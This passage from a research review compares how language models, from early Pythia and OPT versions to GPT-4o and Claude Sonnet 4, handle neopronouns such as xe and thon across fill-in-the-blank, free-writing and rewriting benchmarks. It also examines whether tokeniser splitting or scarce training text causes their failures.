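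| How the text gives the pronouns | he and she | they | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a separate sentence | 69.5% | 27.4% | 9.5% |
| In brackets after the name | 82.2% | 40.9% | 5.9% |
| Average | 75.9% | 34.2% | 7.7% |

The models' accuracy on neopronouns was slightly below the 9% expected from guessing, so they were evidently biased toward pronouns other than the one in the text. Accuracy was highest for thon (18.1%) and xe (14.1%) and lowest for vi (1.0%). Accuracy on neopronouns rose from 4.8% when the text gave only two forms, such as xe and xem, to 9.4% when it gave all five.

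The models also often got he and she wrong when the stated pronoun didn't match the person's name. They chose he correctly for 92.1% of items with a male name but only 34.7% of those with a female name. For she, the figures were 91.4% with a female name and 44.2% with a male one. He and she are among the most common words in English, so rarity can't explain these errors. The models often relied on the name instead of the stated pronoun, which probably lowered their scores on neopronouns too.

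Hossain and colleagues then put examples with correctly filled blanks before each item. The table shows accuracy with zero, six and twenty examples.

| Model | Neopronouns: 0 | 6 | 20 | They: 0 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 6.7% | 45.4% | 30.5% | 33.4% | 66.6% | 51.1% |
| OPT-6.7b | 11.9% | 38.8% | 31.8% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 16.5% | 58.1% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 70.0% | 80.7% |

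The examples used different names and pronouns from the item, so a prompt testing xe might include examples with ze or she, but none with xe. The model learned from them to copy a form from the list, and this raised LLaMA's accuracy on neopronouns from 16.5% to 64.7%. LLaMA could therefore already produce many of these words, but usually didn't without examples.

OPT and LLaMA did worse on *they* with examples than without. Without examples, the models may have been choosing *they* for many people regardless of the stated pronoun, which would have given them a high score on *they* and a low one on neopronouns.

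*I'm fully who I am* (2023) introduced a second test, *TANGO*, in which the model freely continues a prompt. The paper made the prompts from real text from a source for transgender and non-binary people. One begins "Casey is an American actor and they are known for". A program then checks whether the first pronoun in the continuation matches the one in the prompt. Models misgendered people less often when the prompt used he or she than when it used they or a neopronoun.

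### Filling a blank in 2025

In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the MISGENDERED test in July 2025 on five newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first five columns of figures cover items without worked examples. The last two columns average the separate results for eight neopronouns.

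| Model | he | she | they | xe | ze | Eight neopronouns | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 100% | 99.4% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 80.2% | 73.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 71.6% |
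| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 89.1% |

For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, neopronouns were no longer at a disadvantage on this task. Claude was more accurate on "xe" than on "he". Names may again be the reason, since "he" can clash with a name like Elizabeth, but no common name makes a reader expect "xe".

The models in the 2025 test apparently wrote their answers, while those in the 2023 test chose from 11 candidates, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the rise from about 8% to 97% is much too large for this difference to explain.

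DeepSeek-V3 answered 70.0% of *thon* items correctly but only 21.0% of *he* items. It may have given its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Its accuracy on *he* rose to 77.9% when it was given worked examples, which would correct such a problem. Tang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may have had less English training text, but that would hardly make *thon* easier than *he*.

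The weaker models were also less accurate on some forms than others. Across all 11 pronoun sets, Qwen-Turbo was right on 91.2% of items that needed a subject form, such as xe, but on only 34.2% of those that needed a standalone possessive, such as xyrs. GPT-4o's lowest result was 90.4%, for reflexives such as xemself. A test with only subject forms would have missed most of Qwen-Turbo's errors.

In another test, Tang and colleagues gave the models a short text such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often", and the models had to say whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. The text contains no statement about Alex's pronouns, so a model can't answer by copying. The researchers counted "non-binary" as the correct answer for every neopronoun:

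| Model | Neopronoun, male name | Neopronoun, any name | He, female name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.6% | 91.9% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.1% | 89.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 65.7% | 87.8% | 75.7% |

These scores suggest that the models treat xe and similar words as pronouns and associate them with the people who tend to use them. But pronouns don't determine a person's gender, so the answer scored as correct is only the most likely one. A model could also choose "non-binary" because an unfamiliar word appears where he or she would normally be.

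### Continuing a text

*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) tested 22 models on more open-ended writing. The researchers took 200 prompts from TANGO, rewrote each with 11 pronoun sets and added "and" to the end so that the model would continue. One version begins "Sophia is a writer and vi gained some fame". A program collected the pronouns in each continuation and calculated what share belonged to the set used in the prompt.

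Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75% over the 11 pronoun sets, the highest score, followed by GPT-4o with 73% and GPT-4 with 65%. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 22%. Most large models exceeded 90% on *he* and *she*, and the strongest also exceeded 90% on *they*. Results were lower for *xe*, *ze* and *ey*, and generally lowest for *ae*, *co*, *e*, *thon* and *vi*. According to Shan and colleagues, even the most advanced models rarely exceeded 50% on *ae*, *co*, *ze* and *thon*.

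Some neopronouns must have done much better than that in the two leading models. Even if Claude had been perfect on he, she and they, it would have needed about 66% on the eight neopronouns to reach an average of 75%:

(11 × 0.75 − 3) / 8 = 0.66

The same calculation gives at least 63% for GPT-4o. So both models handled neopronouns far better than the 2023 models did, but not nearly as well as they filled in blanks.

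One type of error in this test is replacing the pronoun with one from another set, as GPT-2 did when it continued the prompt about Sophia with "her" and "she". Many models tended to replace xe and ze with she, and ae, co and thon with he. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash used they as a replacement more often than any other model.

A model may also use no pronoun at all. After a prompt in which an auditor would read a book "by emself", GPT-4o wrote that "the auditor" would give feedback independently. Almost half of the continuations by Gemini 1.5 Pro contained no pronoun. Shan and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted to know whether models can use the pronoun. A person who goes by "xe" would probably mind being repeatedly called "the auditor" less than being called "he", but a model that uses "he" for one person and avoids "xe" for another still treats them differently.

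Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes changed "he" to "she" as well. When a prompt said that Sophia was known for "his book", Claude continued with "her book", apparently treating "his" as a mistake.

Shan and colleagues turned the accuracies into a score for how evenly each model treats the pronoun sets:

score = 1 / (1 + standard deviation / mean)

The standard deviation measures how far the accuracies for the 11 sets spread around their mean. If the accuracies are all equal, the standard deviation is zero and the model scores 1. A model that used each pronoun correctly only 10% of the time would therefore get a perfect score, so readers need to consider the average accuracy too.

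The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index is the average of this score and six others. Those cover the tone of the continuations, their toxicity, how much their content changes with the pronoun, stereotypes about hobbies and character, stereotypes about jobs, and maths questions.

| Model | Evenness across pronouns | Overall index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.73 |
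| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Yi-1.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 4 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
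| Gemma 2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Mistral | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Phi-3 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Zephyr | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Vicuna | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The overall index is a poor guide to how a model handles neopronouns. GPT-4o mini has a higher index than Claude Sonnet 4, although it treats the pronoun sets much less evenly. Newer models don't always do better. LLaMA 4, from 2025, treats the sets less evenly than LLaMA 2, from 2023.

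For the stereotype scores, the models continued sentences that give no pronoun, such as "My friend is a doctor". None of the models used a neopronoun. This is weak evidence that they can't use neopronouns, because most human writers wouldn't use one either without some sign that the friend goes by it.

### When two ways of testing disagree

GPT-4o filled in thon correctly in 95.9% of the blanks that Tang and colleagues set, but Shan and colleagues report that even the best models rarely exceed 50% on thon in free writing. Tang and colleagues listed all five forms of the pronoun and required the model to use one, whereas Shan and colleagues used the pronoun in passing and counted its absence as an error. Their program may also have counted pronouns that referred to someone else, such as a plural they for a writer's readers.

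*Agree to Disagree?* made a closer comparison by using the same material for both kinds of test. One compares the probabilities of ready-made sentences that differ only in the pronoun, and the other has the model write. The researchers turned MISGENDERED items into writing tasks by cutting the text off just before the blank and having the model continue. For TANGO, they blanked out the pronoun in a continuation that a model had written and compared the candidates. They tested six freely available models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families.

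The two methods gave different verdicts on 20.2% of items overall and 24.2% of items with xe. Agreement on about 80% may sound high, but two unrelated methods can reach it by chance if both mark most items correct. Suppose each method marks 90 items out of 100 correct, and their verdicts have nothing to do with each other:

| | Correct when writing | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct by probability** | 81 | 9 |
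| **Wrong by probability** | 9 | 1 |

The methods agree on 82 items. The researchers therefore also used the Matthews correlation, which allows for chance agreement. If a and d are the items on which the methods agree, and b and c those on which they disagree, it is:

correlation = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

In the example, a × d and b × c are both 81, so the correlation is 0. For the real MISGENDERED items, it was close to 0 for nearly every model and pronoun. For TANGO, it was between 0.40 and 0.76. A model's choice in a MISGENDERED item therefore barely helps predict whether it will use the right pronoun when it continues the same text.

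The models were also inconsistent when given the same text more than once. The researchers had each model continue every text five times, and for MISGENDERED the results varied most when the person went by xe. A model might use xe in one continuation and he in the next. The results varied less when the prompt included one more correct use of the pronoun.

Two of the researchers then read 2,400 continuations. They found that the automatic check had missed some errors because it considers only the first pronoun, and had wrongly counted some pronouns as errors because they referred to another person. Llama-3.1-70B often avoided pronouns for people who go by xe, though it used the other pronouns correctly. Models sometimes used the wrong form of a neopronoun or replaced it with another, such as ze. Some gave the same pronouns to everyone in a scene, so a programmer who goes by xe might have a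 boss who does too.

Models can also misgender people without using a pronoun, which a program that only checks pronouns would miss. After reading that Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him/his, some models wrote that Elizabeth was a girl.

### Passages about two people

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 model versions on short passages, with and without added sentences about someone else. Without the added sentences, how well left-to-right models handled xe depended heavily on their size. Every OPT and Pythia model with fewer than 2.7 billion parameters scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and the smallest Pythia models scored close to zero. Llama-2-13B scored 96%. Left-to-right models with about 7 billion parameters or more did better on xe than on they, as did most of the encoders.

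*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which examines what happens inside models during this task, describes accuracy as falling steadily from *he* to *she* to *they* to *xe*. That order doesn't hold for the larger models, which are less accurate with *they* than with *xe*.

One added sentence about another person lowered accuracy sharply, as described earlier. With more such sentences, left-to-right models kept getting worse, unlike the encoders.

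Mewes and colleagues found the same pattern in German, where articles and nouns often indicate gender too. The newest model they tested was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When the text included one sentence about another person, 72% of the model's errors repeated that person's pronoun, and this rose to 84% with five such sentences. Three people who filled in a sample of 600 blanks made no errors.

Mewes and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Vagrant Gautam, in which models trained to reason step by step did barely better than chance on English passages about several people. The study's title states that training in formal reasoning improves how models handle pronouns, so such models may have done even worse before that training.

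These errors affect every pronoun, including he, but they are a reason to be cautious about high scores on xe in simpler tests, where a model can succeed by copying.

### Other tasks

People often use language models to rewrite text, and the models can change pronouns in the process. In April 2025, for *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short English texts, once as journalism and once as humour. When the original used *he* or *she*, the models misgendered the person in fewer than 5% of cases. When the original used *they* or no pronoun, the models often added *he* or *she*, usually in line with stereotypes about the person's job, name or title.

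In one text, a Mrs Thompson uses the pronoun they. GPT-4o kept "they" inside a quotation but wrote "she" in the rest of the article. Gemini sometimes read singular they as plural, and turned a neighbour named Mr Jackson into "the Jacksons". The texts contained no neopronouns. A model should be less likely to mistake xe for a plural, since xe has no plural meaning, but it could replace xe with she just as easily.

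Neopronouns make little difference to how well strong models solve maths problems. Shan and colleagues took 100 school-level questions about a named person and wrote 11 versions of each, every one with a different pronoun set. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 92% correctly on average and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85%, with only small differences between pronouns. Still, some strong models solved a few problems with he, she or they but failed them with every neopronoun. The answers usually depend on the numbers, though, and each question involves only one person, so a model hardly needs the pronoun.

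DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, produced a long passage on whether "vi" in one of these questions was a name, a pronoun or a typing error. The question included "vi sells vir back", where "vir" seems to have replaced a "them" that referred to books. If so, the researchers' substitution made the sentence confusing. R1 still averaged 84% on the maths questions, but Shan and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it kept commenting on the texts it was supposed to continue.

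The coreference resolution systems tested in 2019 missed most neopronouns but hardly any uses of he and she. The nearest equivalent test for newer models is the passages about two people, and the results suggest that these models still have difficulty tracking who is who with any pronoun.

Translating neopronouns is also difficult because the other language may have no agreed equivalent. Mewes and colleagues point out that German speakers have not settled on one gender-neutral pronoun. Some use xier, en or dey, and others prefer no pronoun, so a translator translating xe from English has to choose among these or repeat the name. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2023 study of commercial translation systems by Anne Lauscher and others as evidence that language technology fails on neopronouns.

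Software that labels each word with its part of speech can also mislabel a new pronoun, for example as a noun. This may cause errors in later steps, such as working out who did what in a sentence. Mewes and colleagues cite 2023 work by Henrik Björklund and Hannah Devinney on improving this labelling for non-binary pronouns in Swedish.

The Swedish pronoun *hen* began as a rare new word and is now common. As described earlier, a Swedish version of BERT represents *hen* much like the words for he and she in its later layers. But Brandl and colleagues also found that gender-neutral pronouns raise perplexity in Swedish, as they do in Danish and English. A new pronoun can therefore become common and still be harder for a language model to predict than he or she.

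## Whether splitting or scarce data causes the failures

Splitting and scarce text both seem to contribute to the failures. In the main experiment on this question, small language models chose the right form of xe two to three times as often once its forms had their own tokens. But those models had also received extra training on text in which xe was far more common than in ordinary writing. Without that training, they almost never chose the right form.

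### What each explanation predicts

Tokenisers split xe because it is rare, so comparing it with he can't show which of the two does the harm. Rarity may do harm directly, by leaving a model few sentences to learn from, or through the tokeniser, which splits the word into shared pieces. The two explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one thing and leaves the other alone:

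| Change | If splitting does the harm | If scarce text does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give xe its own entry, with the same text | much better | little change |
| Add sentences with xe, with the same tokens | little change | much better |
| Split he into two pieces throughout training | he becomes much worse | little change |

The last of these changes would mean training a new model from scratch, but researchers can make the other two to an existing model.

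Splitting a pronoun into several tokens can't always prevent a model from using it correctly. Llama-2-13B almost certainly splits xem and xyr, because its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, yet it chose the correct pronoun in 96% of Gautam and colleagues' short passages about people who go by xe.

Comparing neopronouns with each other doesn't settle the question either. The Pythia tokeniser splits the forms of thon into 2.2 tokens on average and those of xe and ze into 2.0. Yet in the 2023 test by Hossain and colleagues, models scored higher on thon than on any other neopronoun, including xe and ze, though these scores are averaged over models with several different tokenisers. For most of the models that Shan and colleagues tested, the hardest group included thon as well as co and e, which are such common strings that most vocabularies must contain them. Tang and colleagues blame both the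 unfamiliar shape of neopronouns and their rarity, without separating the two.

### Pythia before any extra training

Ovalle and colleagues tried both changes in *Tokenization Matters* on Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying how language models learn. They used four sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Unlike BERT, these models generate text from left to right and use BPE.

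The tokeniser has a fertility (average tokens per word) of 1.20 for the forms of he and she, because it splits only himself and herself. The average fertility for nine neopronoun sets is 1.87. The paper's table lists xe as one token but xirself as three.

The test items come from MISGENDERED, with extra sentences adapted from TANGO, such as "Upon recognizing Casey, the fan asked … for an autograph." The program compares the same form of different pronouns, such as him, her and xem. Pronoun consistency is then:

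consistency = items where the most probable pronoun is the stated one / all items

Ovalle and colleagues also measured two kinds of grammatical error. To find case errors, they compared all the forms of a single pronoun and checked whether the most probable one fit the gap. Choosing "xir" where the sentence needs "xem" would be a case error. To find injection errors, they put words such as "the", "a" or "these" in front of the pronoun and counted an error if, for example, "the fan asked the xem" was more probable than "the fan asked xem".

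| Model | Consistency: he | she | xe | Case errors: xe | Injection errors: xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| 160M | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 95.4% |
| 410M | 72.8% | 55.9% | 0.05% | 79.9% | 89.9% |
| 1.4B | 78.5% | 66.6% | 0.3% | 76.0% | 92.8% |

If the test uses all five forms equally often, a model that always picked the same form would make case errors 80% of the time. The models' error rates for xe are close to that, so they had learned almost nothing about when to use each form.

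Lower consistency goes with more grammatical errors. The correlation is between −0.53 and −0.63 for case errors and between −0.45 and −0.63 for injection errors, where −1 would mean that one measure always falls as the other rises. Ovalle and colleagues infer that a model with a better grasp of the grammar of neopronouns would misgender people less. But xe does far worse than he and she on all three measures, and that alone could produce these correlations. The correlations also don't show whether splitting or rarity is the cause, since either could keep a model from learning a word's grammar.

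### Giving the forms of xe their own tokens

The researchers call their method pronoun tokenisation parity. It makes the tokeniser treat xe in the same way as he:

1. Add xe, xem, xir and xirs to the vocabulary as whole words, each with and without a capital. Every new entry includes the space before the word. There is no entry for xirself, which can then split into xir and self, just as himself splits into him and self.
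2. Enlarge the embedding table by one row for each new token. In the smallest model, a row has 512 numbers, which start as small random values.
3. Take 462,345 Wikipedia biographies that contain he or she, and replace between 10% and 50% of these pronouns with the matching forms of xe. A program that labels parts of speech helps to decide, for example, whether "her" should become xem or xir.
4. Train the model on these texts for up to five passes. Update either the whole model or only the token embeddings.

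Embedding-only training relies on what the model has already learned from he and she, so in principle xe needs only suitable vectors. It also takes up to 21.5% less computing time.

For comparison, Ovalle and colleagues gave models the same training with the old tokens. The table shows the smallest model's consistency on xe, which was 0.7% before the extra training.

| Pronouns swapped | Old tokens, whole model | Old tokens, embeddings only | New tokens, whole model | New tokens, embeddings only |
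|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 16.8% | 37.8% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 18.5% | 32.4% | 45.5% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 18.2% | 26.8% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 14.1% | 18.5% | 26.7% | 58.4% |

With the old tokens, the first batch of swapped text raised consistency from 0.7% to 14.5%, so scarce data was part of the problem. But swapping five times as many pronouns brought no further gain. At the 10% level, new tokens raised consistency to 37.8% with the same text, which is good evidence that splitting limits how much this model learns from each sentence.

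More swapped text didn't reliably help with the new tokens either. When the researchers trained the whole model, consistency fell from 37.8% to 26.7% as the share of xe rose, which neither explanation predicts. Biographies rarely state a person's pronouns, whereas every test item does, so extra biographies may teach a model to write xe without teaching it to follow stated pronouns. Chance may also play a part. The reported margins of error, about two percentage points, come from resampling, which leaves out differences between training runs.

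The pattern holds in larger models. These are the results for xe with 10% of pronouns swapped:

| Model | Old tokens, whole model | Old tokens, embeddings only | New tokens, whole model | New tokens, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 14.5% | 16.8% | 37.8% | 53.6% |
| 160M | 15.6% | 20.0% | 30.9% | 51.8% |
| 410M | 18.4% | 19.9% | 56.2% | 40.6% |
| 1.4B | 17.9% | 15.5% | 45.0% | 36.3% |

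The lowest result with new tokens, 30.9%, is well above the highest with old ones, 20.0%. Training only the embeddings works better in the two smaller models, while training the whole model works better in the two larger ones. This may be partly because embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model.

Even at the 10% level, xe is far more common than in real text. About one in ten of the pronouns concerned is a form of xe, while Dev and colleagues counted more than 3,000 instances of he for every xe in Wikipedia. A new token starts with random numbers and gets all its meaning from training, so with a few dozen examples it might do no better than the old pieces, or even worse. Swapping pronouns makes up for the shortage of text, but it doesn't show how well new tokens would work with the text people have actually written about users of xe.

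### How much of the gain comes from the tokens

The paper's summary reports an improvement from 14.1% to 58.4% for the smallest model with half the pronouns swapped. The 14.1% is for old tokens and whole-model training, and the 58.4% is for new tokens and embedding-only training. Changing only the training method gives 18.5%, and changing only the tokens gives 26.7%, so neither change alone accounts for much of the improvement at this level. Embedding-only training also used a learning rate ten times as high, so each step changed the embeddings more.

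With the new tokens, the smallest model used the stated pronouns rather than choosing xe for everybody. When 10% of pronouns were swapped and only the embeddings were trained, the new tokens raised its score on xe from 16.8% to 53.6%, while he fell only from 86.5% to 85.0% and she from 72.9% to 72.2%. If the model had been choosing xe for everybody, he and she would have lost about as much as xe gained.

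However, in the version that scored 58.4% on xe, training lowered the score on he from 96.8% to 77.5% and on she from 71.6% to 58.2%. Ovalle and colleagues accept losses of this kind because xe gains so much, but they say the right balance depends on the people affected. The largest model's score on a set of science questions also fell, from 32.2% to 24.9% with new tokens and whole-model training. It fell to 26.2% with the old tokens too, so most of that loss came from the training rather than the new tokens.

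The starting point for a new vector also matters. The researchers tried starting each form of xe from the average of the matching forms of he and she, which did worse than a random start in 13 of the 16 settings they tried. In the 410M model with whole-model training, consistency was 19.0% with the average and 56.2% with random numbers. This is hard to explain, because the average should help if the main difficulty is getting the model to treat xe as a pronoun. A vector halfway between he and she may be so close to both that the model has trouble telling xe apart from them, as the test requires.

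The old tokeniser may not have split every form that received a new token. The single token listed for xe may already have been the version with a space before it. If so, the untrained models failed on xe even where it reached them as a single token, and splitting can't explain those failures. Separate results for xe and xem would help settle this, but the paper reports only averages over all the forms.

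### Whole words receive more probability

A pronoun with its own token might also win more comparisons because models tend to give whole words a higher probability. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measured this advantage while keeping frequency almost constant, by comparing the last strings to get into a vocabulary with the first ones to miss out. These strings are very similar, as with ze and xe in BERT's uncased version.

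The researchers built their own vocabularies and continued past the cut-off to find which strings would have been added next. They then trained models using only the entries up to the cut-off and measured the probability the models assigned to strings on either side of it. Probability should otherwise change smoothly with a string's rank, so a jump at the cut-off is the effect of having an entry. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

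In a model with 57 million parameters (not counting embeddings), the average logarithm of the probability was −7.72 for strings with an entry and −10.60 for those without. The difference is 2.88, which corresponds to a factor of:

e^2.88 ≈ 17.8

For WordPiece, BERT's method, the difference was 2.51, or a factor of about 12. The factor was about 2.7 in models with 850 million parameters and much the same in models with 340 million, so making models larger may not remove the effect entirely. The advantage shrank early in training and then slowly grew again.

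Lesci and colleagues scored split words from left to right, so their result shows that a model is less likely to write a word it has to produce in pieces, and is not just a flaw in the scoring. This is partly because, before training, a model with 32,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1/32,000, so a two-token word starts at about (1/32,000)². In theory, training could remove the difference completely.

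This is the clearest evidence that splitting has an effect separate from that of frequency. It could also partly explain the Pythia results. Suppose a small model gives him a probability of 0.10 and the split form xem 0.01. If giving xem its own vocabulary entry multiplied its probability by 17, xem would be more likely than him, at 0.17, even if the model had learned nothing more about who uses it. However, the factor is an average over thousands of strings, and Lesci and colleagues didn't test pronouns.

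The injection test is much less open to this objection, because it compares sentences that contain the same form of the same pronoun. Any advantage of a whole word should largely cancel out. With 10% of pronouns swapped and whole-model training, new tokens reduced injection errors on xe in every size of model:

| Model | Old tokens | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 89.5% | 27.0% |
| 160M | 69.2% | 14.7% |
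| 410M | 56.6% | 20.7% |
| 1.4B | 36.3% | 20.1% |

In the smallest model, 27.0% is close to the 23.9% for "he" before any extra training. A likely reason is that "the" often comes before "x" in mathematical writing, as in "the x axis", so the piece "x" makes "the xem" look less strange than "the him". A token used only for "xem" has not appeared in such phrases. The gap between old and new tokens is much smaller in the largest model, which may be better at combining the pieces.

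New tokens helped less with case errors. In the smallest model at the 10% level, whole-model training gave an error rate on xe of 60.0% with the old tokens and 56.9% with the new ones. Embedding-only training with the new tokens gave 60.5%. So the model that reached 53.6% consistency still usually picked the wrong form when choosing among xe, xem, xir and the other forms. Across the four model sizes, new tokens with whole-model training reduced case errors in two models and increased them in the other two.

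Samples of free writing from the 410M model show both kinds of progress. The prompt gave Skyler's pronouns and began a sentence about going to a bookstore. Without extra training, the model wrote "Xir is the same as Xirself". After training with the old tokens, it used xe as a subject but also wrote "a good friend of xir", where xem would be correct. After training with new tokens, it mentioned a book "about how to say xir name". There is only one sample from each version of the model, so they illustrate the results but add little evidence.

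### Hashtags, job titles and first names

Words other than pronouns give a better idea of how much splitting matters in general. Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues trained versions of BERT on tweets from different years in *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (2021). Names that become popular after a vocabulary is built have no entry in it, so the 2013 vocabulary splits "griezmann", the surname of a French footballer, into gr, ##ie, ##zman and ##n.

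The researchers trained a model on tweets from 2017 but gave it the 2013 vocabulary. They then tested how well it predicted which of 16 country hashtags belonged to a tweet. It scored 6.57% lower than a model trained on the same text with a 2017 vocabulary. Since the text was the same, the older vocabulary must have caused the lower score.

Out-of-date training text appears to do more damage than an out-of-date vocabulary. On the same task, a model trained on tweets from 2016 scored 0.418, about 25% below the 2017 model's 0.561. The 2016 model's vocabulary may also have been a year old, but a four-year-old vocabulary lowered the score by only 6.57%, so most of the fall probably came from the text. But 6.57% is an average over all tweets, including those without new words, and the loss could be much larger for tweets that depend on a word like "griezmann".

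Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, found no clear effect of splitting on the translation of job titles once they took frequency into account. They studied translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, where many job titles have a male and a female form, such as the German Arzt and Ärztin for a male and a female doctor. The tokeniser tends to split female forms into more pieces, and the models translate them less accurately, but female forms are also rarer. Among forms of similar frequency, the number of tokens had no statistically significant link with accuracy in any of the languages. The study had only 45 to 67 pairs of words per language, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

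Eluz and colleagues then ran an experiment much like the one on Pythia. They trained only the embeddings of a translation model, using sentences with equal numbers of men and women in each job, both with and without new vocabulary entries for the job titles. In German, training with the new entries reduced the gap between male and female forms from 9.6 points to 1.1. Most of that reduction came from the training. The new entries added only a little and made the translations worse overall. In Hebrew, the new entries made the bias worse.

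The difference from xe may come from the pieces the words are split into. German adds "-in" to many job titles to make the female form, so a model can learn what that ending means from other words. The pieces x and em don't indicate a pronoun for a person, so a separate token could help more. The job titles were also in the model's original training text, though less often in their female forms.

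The study supports one part of Dev and colleagues' argument. Eluz and colleagues found that the number of pieces a word is split into is a good guide to how often it occurs in a model's training text, even when that text isn't public. A word's absence from the vocabulary can therefore be useful evidence that the word is rare, without being the main cause of poor results.

First names seem like a good way to separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity, because there are thousands of them and they all do the same job in a sentence. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effects of race and gender. They put 686 American first names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should make no difference to the answer, and recorded which wrong answers BERT chose for each name. For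 example, when the person was called Nichelle, BERT chose wrong answers containing the word "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

These records gave each name a profile. An and Rudinger tested whether a simple program could predict from the profile which of two groups a name belonged to, where chance accuracy was 50%. For most pairs of groups, accuracy was close to 100%. This held for groups that differed only in race or gender, and for groups of the same race and gender whose names had different numbers of tokens, such as Black women's one-token and three-token names.

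But frequency could explain that last result, because one-token names are also more common on average. Comparing two-token names with three-token names would be a fairer test, because they are about equally rare, but the paper doesn't discuss such pairs separately. The study therefore shows that split names behave differently in BERT, but not that splitting is the reason. Replacing names at random in the task's training data made little difference, which suggests that the differences arose in BERT's original training.

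### Models without a word vocabulary

A byte-level model reads text as single bytes, which in ordinary English are single letters, spaces and punctuation marks. It therefore splits both he and xe into two letters. If splitting caused most of the trouble with xe, the performance gap between the two pronouns should be much smaller in such a model than in one of similar quality that uses a vocabulary of words and word pieces. If scarce text caused it, the gap should remain.

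There doesn't appear to be a published test of byte-level models on neopronouns, though the models are good enough for one. According to *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), recent byte-level models handle individual letters better than comparable subword models and roughly match them on common tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Indirect evidence from translation is mixed. *Between words and characters* (2021), a survey of tokenisation methods, describes research on French and Italian, where female forms often add an ending to the male form and so are split into more pieces. Splitting text into single characters instead reduced the resulting disparities somewhat. In *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?* (2021), however, character-level models did better than subword models on a test of gender bias when translating into German, but worse when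 translating into Czech. If splitting were the main source of such bias, removing the difference in splitting should have helped in both languages.

### How people cope with neopronouns

People also find neopronouns harder than *he* and *she*, even though they have no tokeniser. For the 2022 dissertation *From Ey to Ze*, Callaway tested 90 people, a third of whom were non-binary or genderqueer. They read short passages adapted from an Agatha Christie novel one word at a time, pressing a button to move on. Different passages referred to people with *he* or *she*, singular *they*, *it*, a neopronoun (*ey*, *xe* or *ze*), or an invented set with no pattern, such as *po*, *na*, *ki*, *ep* and *ud*. In a second task, participants studied a set of pronouns and then filled in gaps in a story.

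| Pronouns | Extra reading time per pronoun | Wrong answers in the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| he or she | – | 2.5% |
| they, or it for a person | 55 ms, not significant | 10.6% for they, 8.0% for it |
| neopronouns | 164 ms | 25.3% |
| invented sets with no pattern | 300 ms | 55.3% |

The extra time for neopronouns came mainly from occasional long pauses rather than slower reading throughout. Participants who were more familiar with non-binary people and their pronouns filled in more gaps correctly, but they didn't read the neopronouns any faster. The participants were younger than the general population and mostly LGBTQ, so other people might find the task harder.

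These results favour the view that unfamiliarity alone makes a pronoun difficult, whether or not it is split. They don't show how much of a model's difficulty comes from unfamiliarity, since a model may need far more examples than a person does.

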